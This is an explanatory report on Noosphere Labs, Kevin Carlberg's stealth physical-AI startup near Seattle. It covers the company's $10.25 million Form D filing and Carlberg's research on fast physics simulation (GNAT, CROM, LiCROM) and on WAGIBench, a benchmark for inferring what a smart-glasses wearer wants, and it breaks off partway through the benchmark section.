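# Noosphere Labs: Kevin Carlberg's $10.25 million physical AI startup

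## The company, its founder and the August 2026 financing

Noosphere Labs is an artificial intelligence startup near Seattle. Kevin Carlberg, a former AI research director at Meta, incorporated it in early 2026 and is its chief executive. On 10 August 2026, the company notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had raised $10.25 million. Trilogy Equity Partners, a venture capital firm in nearby Bellevue, told the technology news site GeekWire it had led the round. Madrona, a venture capital firm in Seattle, told the site it had "major participation".

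The company has not described a product. Carlberg told GeekWire by phone on the evening of the filing that he was not yet ready to share details. The company's website carried the title "Coming Soon" and the phrases "Human-centered physical intelligence" and "Built for the world we inhabit." Carlberg's own website called the company a "stealth AI startup focused on physical AI and real-world intelligence". (A stealth startup keeps its plans private.) GeekWire could quote nothing else about the company's purpose. Anything more specific is inference, mostly from Carlberg's earlier research.

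The word "noosphere" dates from the 1920s and means a layer of human thought surrounding the planet, as the biosphere is a layer of life. The company spells it Noösphere on its website, with two dots to show that the second "o" is a separate syllable (NOH-uh-sfeer). The name suits a business interested in what people think and want, though Carlberg may have chosen it for another reason.

### Physical AI, with and without robots

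Physical AI is AI that perceives, predicts or acts in the physical world, whether by controlling a robot or by helping a person. Many writers use the term more narrowly, and some of their definitions would exclude an assistant in a pair of glasses.

In the narrow usage, physical AI means machines that do physical work. The World Economic Forum's *Why the next decade of physical AI must be human-centric* (2026) describes machines moving matter on factory floors, in hospital wards, in logistics hubs and in fields. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research organisation called Convergent Robotics to work on safe physical AI, distinguish physical AI, which acts on the physical world directly, from digital AI, which acts on it only through human hands. By this test, smart glasses that remind their wearer to turn off the stove are digital AI even if they can see the kitchen, because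 the wearer turns off the stove.

The wide usage includes them. The World Economic Forum's *Physical AI is helping us understand our world* (2025), published eleven months before the article on robots, gives as examples vehicles that monitor their drivers to reduce distraction, homes that adjust to their occupants and city infrastructure that responds to floods or snowstorms. It argues that physical AI is most valuable for strengthening human workers' analysis, by processing sensor data in real time and passing its findings to decision-makers. On that view, a system can be physical AI even if a person stays in the loop at every step. The Forum also published the article on robots, which gives some idea of how unsettled the term is.

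Noosphere Labs' wording leans towards the wide sense, since "human-centered" suggests a system built around a person. GeekWire read it that way, describing the company's field as AI that helps people interact with the physical world and make sense of it. But that description is the journalist's, and the company's own phrase could also accurately describe control software for warehouse robots. The World Economic Forum, for example, argues for "human-centric" physical AI, by which it means robots that work safely and smoothly alongside people.

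So the wording alone makes an aid to people somewhat more likely than a robot. Carlberg's record is better evidence, since he spent his last years at Meta working on AI for wearable devices. That work centers on the wearable agent, an AI assistant in a device such as smart glasses that takes in what the wearer sees and hears. Much of its input is egocentric video, which is recorded from the wearer's point of view. Developers often interpret this video with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text.

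### Carlberg's career

Carlberg earned a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering at Washington University in St. Louis, then a master's degree and a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, according to The Org's career profile, *Kevin Carlberg*. As a research assistant at Stanford, he specialised in large-scale problems of turbulent flow, which take enormous amounts of computing to simulate. He finished the doctorate in 2011.

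From Stanford he went to the Livermore, California, site of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre that works on national security. He held the laboratories' Truman Fellowship from 2011 to 2014, according to *Kevin Carlberg*, his speaker biography for the 2023 meeting of SIGGRAPH Asia, a computer graphics conference. He stayed for eight years, became a Distinguished Member of Technical Staff, and led a group of staff scientists, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. The group developed methods, known as reduced-order models, for running engineers' large, slow physics simulations in close to real time. According to the biography, he wrote some of the past decade's most highly cited articles in computational physics. Speakers usually supply such texts themselves, so this is best read as his own account.

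He then spent more than five years at Meta. Coursalytics' *Kevin Carlberg*, a biography for a Stanford continuing education programme, lists him as an AI Research Science Manager at Facebook Reality Labs, the part of the company (then still called Facebook) that developed virtual and augmented reality. His team's stated purpose was to use AI to enable the future of augmented and virtual reality. By the time of the later SIGGRAPH Asia biography, he was a director and the purpose had become "human-augmenting AI with wearable computers".

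The later biography also lists the fields in which the team worked:

- embodied AI, which deals with systems that perceive and act from a particular place in the physical world;
- multimodal machine learning, in which a model learns from several kinds of data at once, such as video and sound;
- conversational AI;
- AI-accelerated computational physics, which carried on the Sandia work.

The biography calls the team "cross-organizational". According to GeekWire, the team spanned Reality Labs Research, which worked on future devices, and Fundamental AI Research, Meta's laboratory for basic AI research. It worked on physical AI and simulation for wearable computers and for virtual and mixed reality devices. The research Carlberg ran therefore drew on both of his specialities, fast simulation and assistance to a person. A company that described itself as working on "physical intelligence" could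 plausibly use either or both.

Carlberg's time at Meta ended in late 2024, GeekWire reported, and he announced a sabbatical on his personal website. He incorporated Noosphere Labs in early 2026. In between, a paper he wrote with Meta colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It introduced WAGIBench, a test of whether AI models can work out what the wearer of a device wants. The paper is his most recent published work on wearable agents, but the research comes from Meta, and he may have founded Noosphere on a different idea. Throughout this period he has also been an affiliate associate professor of applied mathematics and mechanical engineering at the University of Washington.

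### What a Form D contains

Noosphere Labs wanted to stay in stealth, but it disclosed its financing because US securities law all but required it to.

A company may not offer or sell securities in the United States unless it registers the offering with the SEC or qualifies for an exemption. Registration requires extensive disclosure, so startups nearly always rely on an exemption, and most use a set of rules called Regulation D. Sales of this kind are called private placements. A company that uses Regulation D has to file a short notice called Form D. According to the SEC's *What is Form D?*, the notice is due within 15 days after the first sale, costs nothing to file, and appears on EDGAR, the agency's public database.

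The rules do not let a company keep the notice private. Dunshee's *Form D* (2026) reprints twelve questions and answers on the subject by SEC staff. A speech by SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2026) dates them to 23 January 2026. According to the staff, a company cannot request confidential treatment for anything the form requires, and it generally cannot withdraw a form after filing it. A company that files late does not lose the exemption for that reason alone, but it must still file.

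The SEC's *Form D*, in an edition with instructions, has sixteen items. The company gives its name, legal form, year of incorporation and street address (not a post office box), and names its executive officers, directors and promoters. It selects its industry and revenue range from lists, though it may tick "Decline to Disclose" for revenue. It identifies the exemption it relies on, the date of the first sale and the type of security. It also reports how much it is offering, how much it has sold and how much is left, along with any commissions to brokers and any proceeds that will go to the named officers, directors or promoters. The last figures it gives are the number of investors who have bought so far and how many of them are not accredited.

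An accredited investor is someone the law presumes can understand and bear the risk of an unregistered investment. According to the SEC's investor bulletin *Private Placements under Regulation D*, an individual can qualify through income, net worth or certain professional qualifications in finance. The person's income must have exceeded $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 together with a spouse, and be expected to do so again this year. Net worth must exceed $1 million, not counting the person's home. A company that sells only to accredited investors may decide what to tell them, but one that sells to anyone else must disclose certain information about itself, including financial statements.

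The form has no item for the investors' names, the share price, the company's valuation, the name of the round or the product. A company can therefore complete it correctly without disclosing what it makes.

A Form D is narrow but fairly good evidence. Someone with authority has to sign it on the company's behalf, and an intentional misstatement is a federal crime, so it carries a stronger guarantee than a press release. But it is still the company's own account. In its bulletin, the SEC stresses that it does not approve any offering, and describes a case in which sellers allegedly used their Form D filings to persuade investors that their firm was registered.

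### The figures in the Noosphere Labs filing

The reported contents of the filing are more exact than the headline sum.

| Entry on the form | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Total amount offered | $10,499,991 |
| Amount sold by the filing date | $10,249,995 |
| Amount left to sell | $249,996 |
| Investors so far | 10, all accredited |
| Place of business | Kirkland, Washington |
| Directors | Amy McCullough and Tyler Simpson, among those listed |

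Kirkland is a city across Lake Washington from Seattle, which is why some accounts place the company in Seattle and others near it.

Noosphere Labs must have used Rule 506 of Regulation D, because it offered about $10.5 million and Rule 504 caps offerings at $10 million in any twelve months. Rule 506 has no cap and comes in two versions. Under Rule 506(b), a company may not advertise for investors, but it may include up to 35 who are not accredited. Under Rule 506(c), it may advertise, but it may sell only to accredited investors and must take reasonable steps to verify that they are accredited. Noosphere Labs has a "Coming Soon" page and a founder who declines to discuss the company, so it does not appear to have advertised, and Rule 506(b) is more likely.

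If Noosphere Labs met its filing deadline, its first investor committed on 24 July 2026 or later. The 15-day filing period runs from the day the first investor became irrevocably bound by contract to invest, according to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017), and a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. Fifteen days from Friday, 24 July is Saturday, 8 August, so the deadline would have moved to Monday, 10 August, the day the company filed.

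The company reported selling $10,249,995 in securities, but not all of that was new cash, because the total includes a converted SAFE. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract under which an investor pays a startup now and receives shares later, when the startup next sells shares to investors. This lets a very young company raise money without first agreeing on a share price. When the SAFE converts, the company can count the resulting shares in the new offering even though it received the money for them earlier.

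Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backer paid the company $2 million in February under a SAFE. In August the SAFE turns into shares, and other investors pay $8.25 million for new shares. The company enters $10.25 million on its Form D as the total amount of securities sold, but only $8.25 million of that is new cash. It received the other $2 million in February and may have already spent some of it on salaries and computers.

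The reported figures don't include the size of the SAFE, so the $10.25 million could exceed the new cash by a little or a lot. It is accurate as the amount investors have put in through this offering, including the early money, but it overstates what the company received in the summer of 2026. Any early investment in Noosphere Labs reported later may be this same SAFE, in which case adding it to the total would count it twice.

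The $249,996 left to sell is about 2.4% of the offering. The company may have sold it since, which would bring the round to $10.5 million. The public database might not show this, because the rules do not require a company to amend its notice for changes in the amount sold, the amount remaining or the number of investors.

### The investors and directors

Ten investors had bought by the filing date, but only two firms, Trilogy and Madrona, have publicly identified themselves. If each counts once, eight others took part. The number of separate backers may be lower than ten, because a venture firm sometimes invests through more than one fund and each fund can count as an investor. Even if both firms used two funds, six investors would remain unidentified. They could be smaller funds, wealthy individuals or whoever held the SAFE, which converted into shares.

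A Form D does not name investors, so the account of each firm's role relies on what it told GeekWire. The filing offers some support for Trilogy's account, because one of the directors the company listed, Amy McCullough, is a managing director at the firm, and the investor that leads a round commonly takes a board seat. Leading a round usually means negotiating its terms, and often investing the largest sum. The filing offers no similar support for Madrona's account, as neither of the directors GeekWire named comes from that firm. There is little reason to doubt Madrona's confirmation, since the firm would know what it invested in, but "major participation" does not specify an amount. How the two firms and the other investors divided the $10.25 million is not public.

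Both firms are local, with offices a short drive from Kirkland. Madrona has also backed much larger AI financings. Noeri, which helps businesses build specialised AI from their own data, lists Madrona among its backers on its home page, *The plural of intelligence*, and announces there that it has raised $110 million.

The other director GeekWire named, Tyler Simpson, is a software executive from the Seattle area. He spent eleven years at Microsoft, co-founded the commute-management startup Luum, and most recently worked at Meta as a director and technical program manager, where his time overlapped with Carlberg's. The form has separate boxes for executive officers and directors, and GeekWire reported Simpson only as a director. It is unclear whether he is also a co-founder or works at the company day to day.

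### The type of round and the $41 million valuation

VCBacked's *Noosphere Labs* lists the financing as a seed round of $10.3 million, rounded up from $10.25 million, but other startup databases label the round differently. A seed round is usually a startup's first substantial outside funding, and later rounds are named by letter, starting with Series A. "Seed" is therefore a reasonable label for the financing of a company that was months old and had shown no product. But the SEC form has no line for the label, and neither investor used one in the remarks that GeekWire reported. The databases may have made different guesses from the amount raised and the company's age.

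One data site puts the company's value at $41 million, but no filing or statement by the company or its investors supports that number. A valuation probably exists, since a SAFE normally converts when a company sells shares at an agreed price, and a price per share implies a value for the whole company. The parties have not published it.

The $41 million figure is also suspicious because it is exactly four times $10.25 million. If it is the company's value after the investment, the investors bought exactly a quarter of the company. If it is the value before the investment, the company was worth $51.25 million afterwards and they bought exactly a fifth. A database might assume a round percentage like these when it has only the size of the round. Investors and founders do sometimes negotiate in round percentages, so the figure could be right, either by coincidence or because someone leaked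 it. Without a source, though, it adds no information beyond the size of the round.

The company appears to have announced nothing further between August and early December 2026. Its next required disclosure would be a new Form D if it sells securities in another Regulation D offering, due within 15 days of the first sale. If the August offering is still open after a year, the company must also file an amendment by 10 August 2027 that updates every item on the form.

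## Carlberg's research on fast physical simulation

At Sandia and later at Meta, Carlberg developed reduced-order models, which track a few numbers instead of the thousands or millions in a full simulation. The most relevant papers appeared between 2012 and 2023. They are good evidence of his expertise, but weaker evidence of what he is building in 2026.

### Why detailed simulations are slow

A simulation describes a physical system at one moment by a list of N numbers, its state x. For air flowing around a car, the list might contain the density, velocity and energy of the air at every point of a fine grid. The laws of physics then give the rate at which each number changes:

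dx/dt = f(x, t)

The function f takes the current state and the time, and returns N rates of change. The computer calculates f, moves the state forward by a small time step, and repeats. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid multiplies N by eight and often requires shorter time steps. Very detailed simulations can take months on thousands of processor cores, according to *Model reduction of dynamical systems on nonlinear manifolds using deep convolutional autoencoders* (Lee and Carlberg, 2018).

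An engineer who needs a single answer may accept that. But a controller that simulates the effect of its next move needs the result before it moves, and a designer comparing thousands of shapes needs thousands of runs.

Reduced-order models work because most conceivable states of a physical system never occur. The air at neighbouring points around a car, for example, speeds up and slows down together in recurring patterns. If a few dozen patterns account for nearly all the variation, the computer can track how much of each is present instead of tracking every grid point.

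### Building a reduced-order model

The engineer first runs the full simulation several times, under different conditions, and saves snapshots of the state. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, then finds the patterns that reproduce the snapshots with the least squared error. (Statisticians use the same calculation in principal component analysis. In fluid dynamics its name is proper orthogonal decomposition.) These patterns become the columns of a matrix V. If the state has a million entries and the engineer keeps 50 patterns, V has a million rows and 50 columns. The reduced model writes every state as

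x ≈ x₀ + Vq

Here x₀ is a fixed reference state, usually the starting state, and q is a list of 50 numbers, each giving the amount of one pattern to add.

The model now needs a rule for how q changes. Substituting the approximation into the original equation gives V dq/dt = f(x₀ + Vq, t), which amounts to a million equations for 50 unknowns. In general no choice of dq/dt satisfies them all, so there is some leftover error. The usual method, Galerkin projection, requires this error to be perpendicular to every column of V. If the columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the result is

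dq/dt = Vᵀ f(x₀ + Vq, t)

which is 50 equations for 50 unknowns. This choice also makes the leftover error as small as it can be at each instant, a known result that Carlberg, Barone and Antil (2015), in *Galerkin v. least-squares Petrov–Galerkin projection in nonlinear model reduction*, prove again at the start of their analysis.

Galerkin models of fluids often fail. Some become unstable, so that their computed values grow without limit, and adding more patterns can make the answer worse. Turbulence is especially difficult because small eddies dissipate energy in a real flow, and a short list of dominant patterns leaves them out.

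Carlberg's papers favour an alternative, least-squares Petrov–Galerkin projection (LSPG). It starts from the fact that a computer moves in finite time steps and never solves the equation at an instant. Under one simple stepping rule, backward Euler, the new state has to satisfy

x_new − x_old − Δt f(x_new, t_new) = 0

where Δt is the length of the step. LSPG substitutes x₀ + Vq for the new state and searches for the q that brings the left-hand side closest to zero, measured by its sum of squares. It therefore minimises the error in the equation that the computer actually solves. Adding a pattern can never increase the minimum for a given step, because the search still includes every state it could reach before.

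A small leftover error doesn't guarantee an accurate solution, but LSPG has produced stable simulations of turbulent, compressible flows on which Galerkin projection became unstable. Carlberg and his co-authors also found that the two methods become the same as the time step shrinks to zero. So although shorter steps normally make a simulation more accurate, they can remove LSPG's advantage. On a turbulent flow with over a million unknowns, lengthening the step to an intermediate value cut both the error and the running time by about a factor of ten.

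### Evaluating only a sample of the equations

The model is now smaller but not much faster. Although q has only 50 entries, the computer still has to calculate all million entries of f at every step before compressing them to 50. To save time, it must calculate only a few of them, which is called hyper-reduction.

Carlberg's version is GNAT, short for Gauss–Newton with approximated tensors. He is the first of four authors on the paper that applied it to turbulent flow, which lists him at Sandia. The preparatory runs save the leftover errors as well as the states, and the engineer extracts patterns from both. During the fast run, the computer calculates the leftover error at a few hundred grid points, fits a combination of the error patterns to those values, and uses the result to estimate the error on the rest of the grid. It then chooses q to make that estimate small.

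In *The GNAT method for nonlinear model reduction*, Carlberg, Farhat and colleagues (2012) tested this on air flowing past the Ahmed body, a simplified car shape used as a benchmark in aerodynamics. The full simulation had over 17 million unknowns and took 13.28 hours on 512 cores. The reduced model used 283 patterns, sampled the equations at 378 grid points, and took 3.88 hours on 4 cores, or 438 times fewer core-hours. Its drag differed from the full simulation's by an average of 0.68% of the drag's range.

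The 438-fold reduction was in computing resources. Running time fell by much less, from about 13 hours to about 4. Adding cores cut the reduced model's time to 1.94 hours on 12 cores, but it took slightly longer on 16. That speed is useful to a car designer with many shapes to test, but far too slow for a device that has to respond to a person.

The test was also easier than a real application, because Carlberg and colleagues ran the reduced model on the same flow they had used to build it. The model reproduced a known answer with little computation. They left predicting new flows around the body for later, though they did try new settings on a much smaller problem with a moving shock wave. Even on the known flow, two rival methods became unstable within a few time steps, and a third stalled.

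### Why a moving pulse defeats a linear basis

All of this assumes that adding a few patterns together can reproduce any state the system reaches. That isn't true of some very simple systems.

In one example, a pulse moves steadily to the right along a line of 1,000 grid points without changing shape. The state is 1 at the ten neighbouring points the pulse covers and 0 everywhere else. The full simulation tracks 1,000 numbers, although the position of the pulse alone determines all of them.

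Describing the pulse by adding patterns to a flat line takes many patterns. Averaging a snapshot with the pulse on the left and one with the pulse on the right gives two pulses of half height, not one pulse in the middle. The line has room for 100 pulses side by side, and no mixture of snapshots from 99 of those positions puts anything in the remaining one. Describing the pulse exactly in all 100 positions therefore takes 100 patterns.

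Accepting an approximation doesn't help much. For any choice of n patterns, the error for at least one of the 100 states is at least √(1 − n/100) of the pulse's size. This minimum is 71% with 50 patterns and still 10% with 99.

The Kolmogorov n-width is the worst-case error of the best possible set of n patterns. When heat spreads through a metal bar, the width falls quickly as n grows, because heat flow smooths out sharp features and a few broad patterns suffice. It falls slowly for sharp features that keep their shape as they travel, such as shock waves and flame fronts. Better projection methods can't fix this, because the limit applies to every linear basis.

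### Replacing the basis with a neural network

Lee and Carlberg, both at Sandia when they wrote their paper, replaced the matrix V with a neural network g:

x ≈ x_ref + g(q)

For the pulse, g could be the rule "draw a pulse at position q". No matrix can express that rule, but a network can learn it. Geometrically, a linear basis confines the state to a flat surface in the space of all possible states, while g allows a curved surface that follows the states the system reaches.

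They obtained g by training an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder reduces the N numbers of a snapshot to a few, and the decoder, which serves as g, expands those few back into a full state. Training requires only the snapshots that an engineer would have saved for a linear basis anyway.

Although a network has replaced the basis, the model still uses the original equations to predict how the system moves, through a version of Galerkin projection or LSPG adapted to the curved surface. At each step, the LSPG version searches for the q whose decoded state leaves the smallest error in the equations.

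For the model to represent every state exactly, q generally needs at least one entry for time and one for each setting that the user can vary. Lee and Carlberg tested how close they could get to that minimum on two problems. Each problem had two settings, so the minimum was three entries.

One problem was Burgers' equation, a standard simple model of a shock wave, with 256 unknowns. They trained on 80 simulations and tested on two combinations of settings not used in training. With five numbers in q, the LSPG version had an error of about 0.1%, while linear models of the same size had errors of about 10%. Even the best possible linear basis with 50 patterns did not get the error down to 0.1%.

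The other problem was a hydrogen flame with 8,192 unknowns. Three numbers were enough for an error below 0.1%, while linear models with three patterns had errors above 40%. The best three patterns could have represented the flame with an error of around 5%, so most of the linear models' error came from their reduced equations, which did not produce the best available combination of patterns.

These results are impressive for accuracy but include no savings in computing time. The decoder still produced every value on the grid, and the authors left hyper-reduction for future work. Training the network also took much more computation than finding a linear basis and involved many more design choices. Both problems were tiny compared with the car test, which had 17 million unknowns. The paper shows that a very short q can describe a travelling front, which is a necessary step towards simulating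 one quickly.

### CROM: a model without a fixed grid

Another drawback of this kind of autoencoder is that it outputs values on one particular grid, so a finer grid requires a new network. The convolutional layers that Lee and Carlberg used also require data laid out regularly, like an image, so they can't handle the irregular meshes that engineers use for complicated shapes.

At Meta, Carlberg and his academic collaborators avoided both problems by giving the network a position as an extra input. If u(s, t) is the value of some physical quantity at position s and time t, the approximation is

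u(s, t) ≈ g(s, q(t))

In the pulse example, g takes the pulse's position and any point on the line, and returns the height at that point. The model no longer uses the 1,000 grid points. Researchers call this kind of network a neural field or an implicit neural representation.

The idea first appeared in *Model reduction for the material point method via an implicit neural representation* (Chen, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2021). Carlberg is the last of its four authors and is listed with Meta Reality Labs Research. The material point method simulates a solid as a cloud of particles. At every step it transfers the particles' motion to a grid, computes the forces there, and transfers the result back. It handles fractures and collisions well, but the transfers take a lot of computation. In the reduced version, a network takes a particle's original position and q and returns the particle's current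 position, so it can place particles that were not in the training simulations. The paper reports roughly tenfold computational savings with negligible errors in simulations with millions of particles, some of which ran in real time.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *CROM*, extended the approach to many other physical equations. CROM stands for continuous reduced-order modeling, and Carlberg is the eighth of nine authors, again with a Meta affiliation. Each time step has three parts:

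1. The program evaluates the network at a small set of sample points, which gives the value of the field there and how steeply it varies.
2. It applies the original physical equation at those points to find the values one step later.
3. It searches for the q whose field best fits the new values, and continues from that q.

The CROM team ran almost the same test as the pulse example, but with a smooth pulse on 100 grid points. CROM tracked the pulse with one number, while a linear basis needed 16. The linear basis needed far fewer than 100 because a smooth, wide pulse overlaps with copies of itself at nearby positions. The team trained and tested on the same simulation, so the result demonstrates compression but provides little evidence about prediction.

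The main speed test simulated a soft pig being twisted and stretched. The full simulation had 199,824 unknowns, while CROM used two numbers and 40 sample points. CROM ran 41 to 109 times faster than the full simulation, depending on the processor, with an error of 1.46%. A linear model that also used two numbers had an error of 5.76% and used 26 times as much memory as CROM. The test was harder than the one for GNAT because the material's stiffness differed from the values in the training simulations.

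The paper's summary also includes some larger ratios. With three numbers in q, CROM was 79 times more accurate than a linear basis and 49 times more accurate than an earlier autoencoder, and it used 39 and 132 times less memory. The memory figures are easy to explain: the other models store something for every mesh point, and CROM does not. The accuracy figures need more care, for two reasons:

- The comparison holds the length of q equal, which favours CROM. A linear basis improves as it gains patterns, while CROM hardly improves with a longer q.
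- The paper generally measures this kind of error as a mean square. If it did so here, 79 times more accurate means that the typical error was about nine times smaller.

Because CROM isn't tied to a single mesh, it can change the number of points it uses during a simulation. When simulating a soft block falling onto obstacles, it used 8 points while the block fell and switched to 2,065 when the block hit something. This made the calculation 35 to 48 times faster than reduced models tied to the fine mesh. The timing covers only the part of each step that applies the physical equation, and the researchers don't expect a similar gain in problems where the mesh has no reason to change.

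CROM's most important limit, which it shares with other reduced-order models, is that it can represent only states similar to those in its training data. In one fluid test, it gave plausible results at viscosities up to five times the highest value in training because the resulting flows still resembled flows the network could represent.

### LiCROM: back to a linear basis

The next paper partly reversed course. Chang, Chiaramonte and colleagues (2023), in *LiCROM*, saw visual errors when they applied CROM to soft objects, and returned to adding patterns together. Carlberg is one of six authors, and Meta is again his affiliation. The difference from older linear models is that each pattern is a neural field, with a value at every point in space:

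u(s, t) = W(s) q(t)

Here u is the displacement of the material that started at position s, and W(s) contains the value of every pattern at that position.

Tracking the material instead of fixed points in space avoids much of the difficulty that arose with the pulse. If a whole object slides to the right, every part of it has the same displacement, so one uniform pattern describes the motion however far the object goes.

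Linearity also makes the fitting step fast, because for a fixed set of sample points the computer can do most of the calculation for the best q once and reuse the result at every step. The drawback is that q is longer, with 20 numbers in all of the paper's examples. The table gives the results for five of the seven examples, all run on an Intel Core i7 laptop processor.

| Simulation | Points in full mesh | Full model, per step | LiCROM, per step | Speedup | Training time |
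|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling on an armadillo figure | 100,000 | 335 ms | 6 ms | 56× | 7.7 hours |
| Animals rolling down a slope | 40,000 | 350 ms | 8 ms | 43× | 10.6 hours |
| Tearing a plate | 20,000 | 323 ms | 11 ms | 29× | 4.1 hours |
| Punching holes in a cube | 20,000 | 288 ms | 13 ms | 22× | 16.0 hours |
| Squashing five different shapes | 20,000 | 142 ms | 8 ms | 17× | 4.9 hours |

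A user could pull on the simulated armadillo and watch it respond at 30 frames per second, then swap in a different figure while the simulation was running. The model had trained only on the armadillo, but the new figures moved believably, and their thinner arms wobbled faster. An older reduced model would have trouble with the tearing and hole-punching examples, because cutting an object changes its mesh.

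The swap worked because the new figures were not too different. The model sometimes missed surface details on unfamiliar shapes, and it failed when the size of the object or the forces on it differed greatly from the training examples. A neural field also produces an answer for every position, including regions with no training data, and its output doesn't show which answers are guesses.

### Simulators that learn the laws of motion

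In all of these methods, a person supplies the physical equations and the computer solves them. Other simulators learn from examples both how to compress the state and how it changes. In their paper on the material point method, Chen and Carlberg acknowledge that such simulators can be extremely fast, since they have no equations to solve. They reject them because they can violate basic physical laws, their errors are hard to analyse, and they often fail in unfamiliar situations. In the CROM paper, the reduced model conserved energy in a simulation of heat flow, which offers some support for this view.

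But the CROM paper also acknowledges its method's main limitation, which is that it works only if someone knows the equation governing the system. That requirement is reasonable for a block of rubber or the air around a car, but severe for a kitchen, where the relevant objects include a half-full pan, a tea towel and a person.

Much of the later work has instead focused on world models, networks that learn, largely from video, to predict how a scene will change. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Meta's V-JEPA 2, both from 2025, are prominent examples, and neither required anyone to write down the physics of the scenes. Genie 3 generates a scene as a user moves through it. V-JEPA 2 predicts a compressed description of what comes next rather than the full picture, and Meta used it to plan the movements of robot arms.

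World models lack the guarantees that come from solving a known equation, but they can be tried on almost any scene a camera can record. They are probably the better choice for a company that wants to interpret a wearer's surroundings. Carlberg's experience would still be relevant, because V-JEPA 2 and CROM both compress a large amount of data into a much smaller description and then compute how that description changes.

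### Possible uses in a wearable or a robot

Noosphere Labs has not said that it uses reduced-order models, neural fields or any other method from these papers. If it does use them, these methods would suit some products better than others.

The closest fit is a headset or a pair of glasses that displays virtual objects. Chang and colleagues intend LiCROM for virtual reality and games, and they ran it on a general-purpose processor because the graphics chip in such a device is already in use drawing the picture. The CROM paper also suggests that the method's speed on ordinary processors could make it practical for mobile and virtual reality devices. With this kind of model, a virtual cushion could give way under the wearer's hand. However, neither paper reports a test on a headset or a phone, and glasses have less computing power and a much smaller battery than a laptop.

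A robot could use fast simulation to plan. In model predictive control, which Carlberg's Sandia papers mention as an application, a controller simulates several possible actions, begins the one with the best result, and then plans again. If a robot handling a soft object compared ten actions and simulated each for 50 steps, the full model would need almost three minutes at the armadillo's 335 milliseconds per step. LiCROM would need three seconds at 6 milliseconds per step. That is still slow for a robot that has to react to a slipping object, so the robot would need to run the simulations in parallel or use a simpler model.

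Carlberg's research on fast simulation applies less directly to an assistant that helps people with real objects. Before it could simulate a stack of boxes, the assistant would have to estimate their shapes, weights and materials from a camera, and errors in those estimates could matter more than the speed of the simulation. Many useful kinds of help need no simulation. For example, a reminder to turn off the stove depends on recognising that the stove is on and that the wearer has finished cooking.

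Carlberg's simulation research therefore makes a virtual reality or robotics company plausible, but doesn't show that either is likely. The research also gives only a limited commercial advantage, because the methods are public and the CROM team has released its code.

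## Inferring what a wearer of smart glasses wants

Carlberg's other line of research, on wearable agents, fits the phrase "human-centered physical intelligence" more closely. He and colleagues at Meta wrote *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao et al., 2025), the paper on WAGIBench, or Wearable Agent Goal Inference Benchmark. Goal inference means working out what a person wants from context, without a stated request. GeekWire's report on Noosphere Labs highlighted one result from the benchmark, that the best AI models gave a relevant answer only 55% of the time. That figure is easy to misread, and it describes models from early 2025.

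### The task

An assistant in smart glasses normally waits for its wearer to ask for something. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), an overview of Meta's research, notes that making a request can be as much work as doing the task if the wearer has to specify every detail. Glasses that already capture the wearer's surroundings could supply the details the wearer leaves out, or even the whole request.

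The clues are scattered, though. According to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, they may lie in what the wearer sees or handles, where the wearer's attention is, and what happened moments or days earlier. WAGIBench therefore gives a model four kinds of evidence:

- video from the wearer's point of view;
- audio, in the form of a written transcript;
- digital context, meaning the contents of apps such as the wearer's calendar and messages;
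- longitudinal context, meaning descriptions of what the wearer did and asked for on earlier occasions.

From this evidence, the model has to name one thing the wearer might want to do on a phone. It picks a type of action from a list and fills in the details. The types include searching the web, saving a note, setting a reminder, sending a message, shopping, translating and controlling a device such as a lamp. If the wearer is struggling with a Rubik's cube, for example, a good answer is a search for tutorials.

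In this research, "goal" therefore means only a digital task that would help the wearer. The model has to identify such a task, even though the wearer's goal in the ordinary sense is to solve the cube.

### From a script to a test case

Video of daily life rarely comes with a record of what the person wanted. Some researchers have used language models to guess the goals in existing video collections, but nobody knows whether the guesses are right. Those collections also contain few of the moments when an assistant would be most useful, such as when someone leaves home without their keys. Veerabadran and colleagues instead wrote the goals first, then paid people $50 an hour to act out scenes that would lead to those goals.

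In one of their scripts, the participant gathers some recyclables to sort before recording. Then, wearing Aria glasses, which Meta makes for research, the participant puts one object in the recycling bin, with a second object of a different type ready in front of them. The reference goal, or correct answer, is to look up whether the second object is recyclable. Participants choose the object, so one might use styrofoam and another toilet paper.

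Three raters then watched each recording. Each decided whether to accept it, noted the object, and marked where the relevant part began and ended. The team kept a recording if at least two raters accepted it and all three broadly agreed on the object and the timing. The raters' notes complete the reference goal. For the participant with styrofoam, the goal becomes searching for whether styrofoam is recyclable. A model later receives the marked part of the video, without the script, and has to produce a similar goal.

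348 participants acted out 165 scripts set in kitchens, offices, gyms and other everyday places, producing 3,477 usable recordings, about 21 per script. They recorded 264 hours of video. Quality checks reduced this to 155 hours, and trimming each recording to its marked part left 29 hours, or about 30 seconds per recording.

That last cut makes the test easier than real use, because people have already picked out the relevant half-minute. An assistant running all day would have to find it in hours of irrelevant video.

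About two thirds of the goals are searches, so a model that always proposed a search would usually get the type of action right, though it would still have to search for the right thing. The overall scores are therefore a weaker measure of how well a model handles rarer actions, such as sending a message or switching off a lamp.

A more basic limit is that scriptwriters chose the goals. The participant holding the styrofoam may not have wanted to look anything up. The team later checked that strangers could work out the intended goals from the videos, which shows that the scenes are understandable but not how often people in the same situation would want that help.

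### Invented app data and past routines

To protect participants' privacy, the team used a language model to invent the app data. For each recording, the team took a main character and five acquaintances from a collection of fictional people, along with a date and time. The model then wrote plausible contents for seven apps: Calendar, Messaging, Notes, Search, Videos, Maps and Music.

When a script requires a particular clue, such as a message asking whether a pet has eaten, the language model adds it to the right app. Only about a quarter of the recordings have such a clue, and in the rest the app data is just a distraction. The app data averages nearly 9,000 characters per recording.

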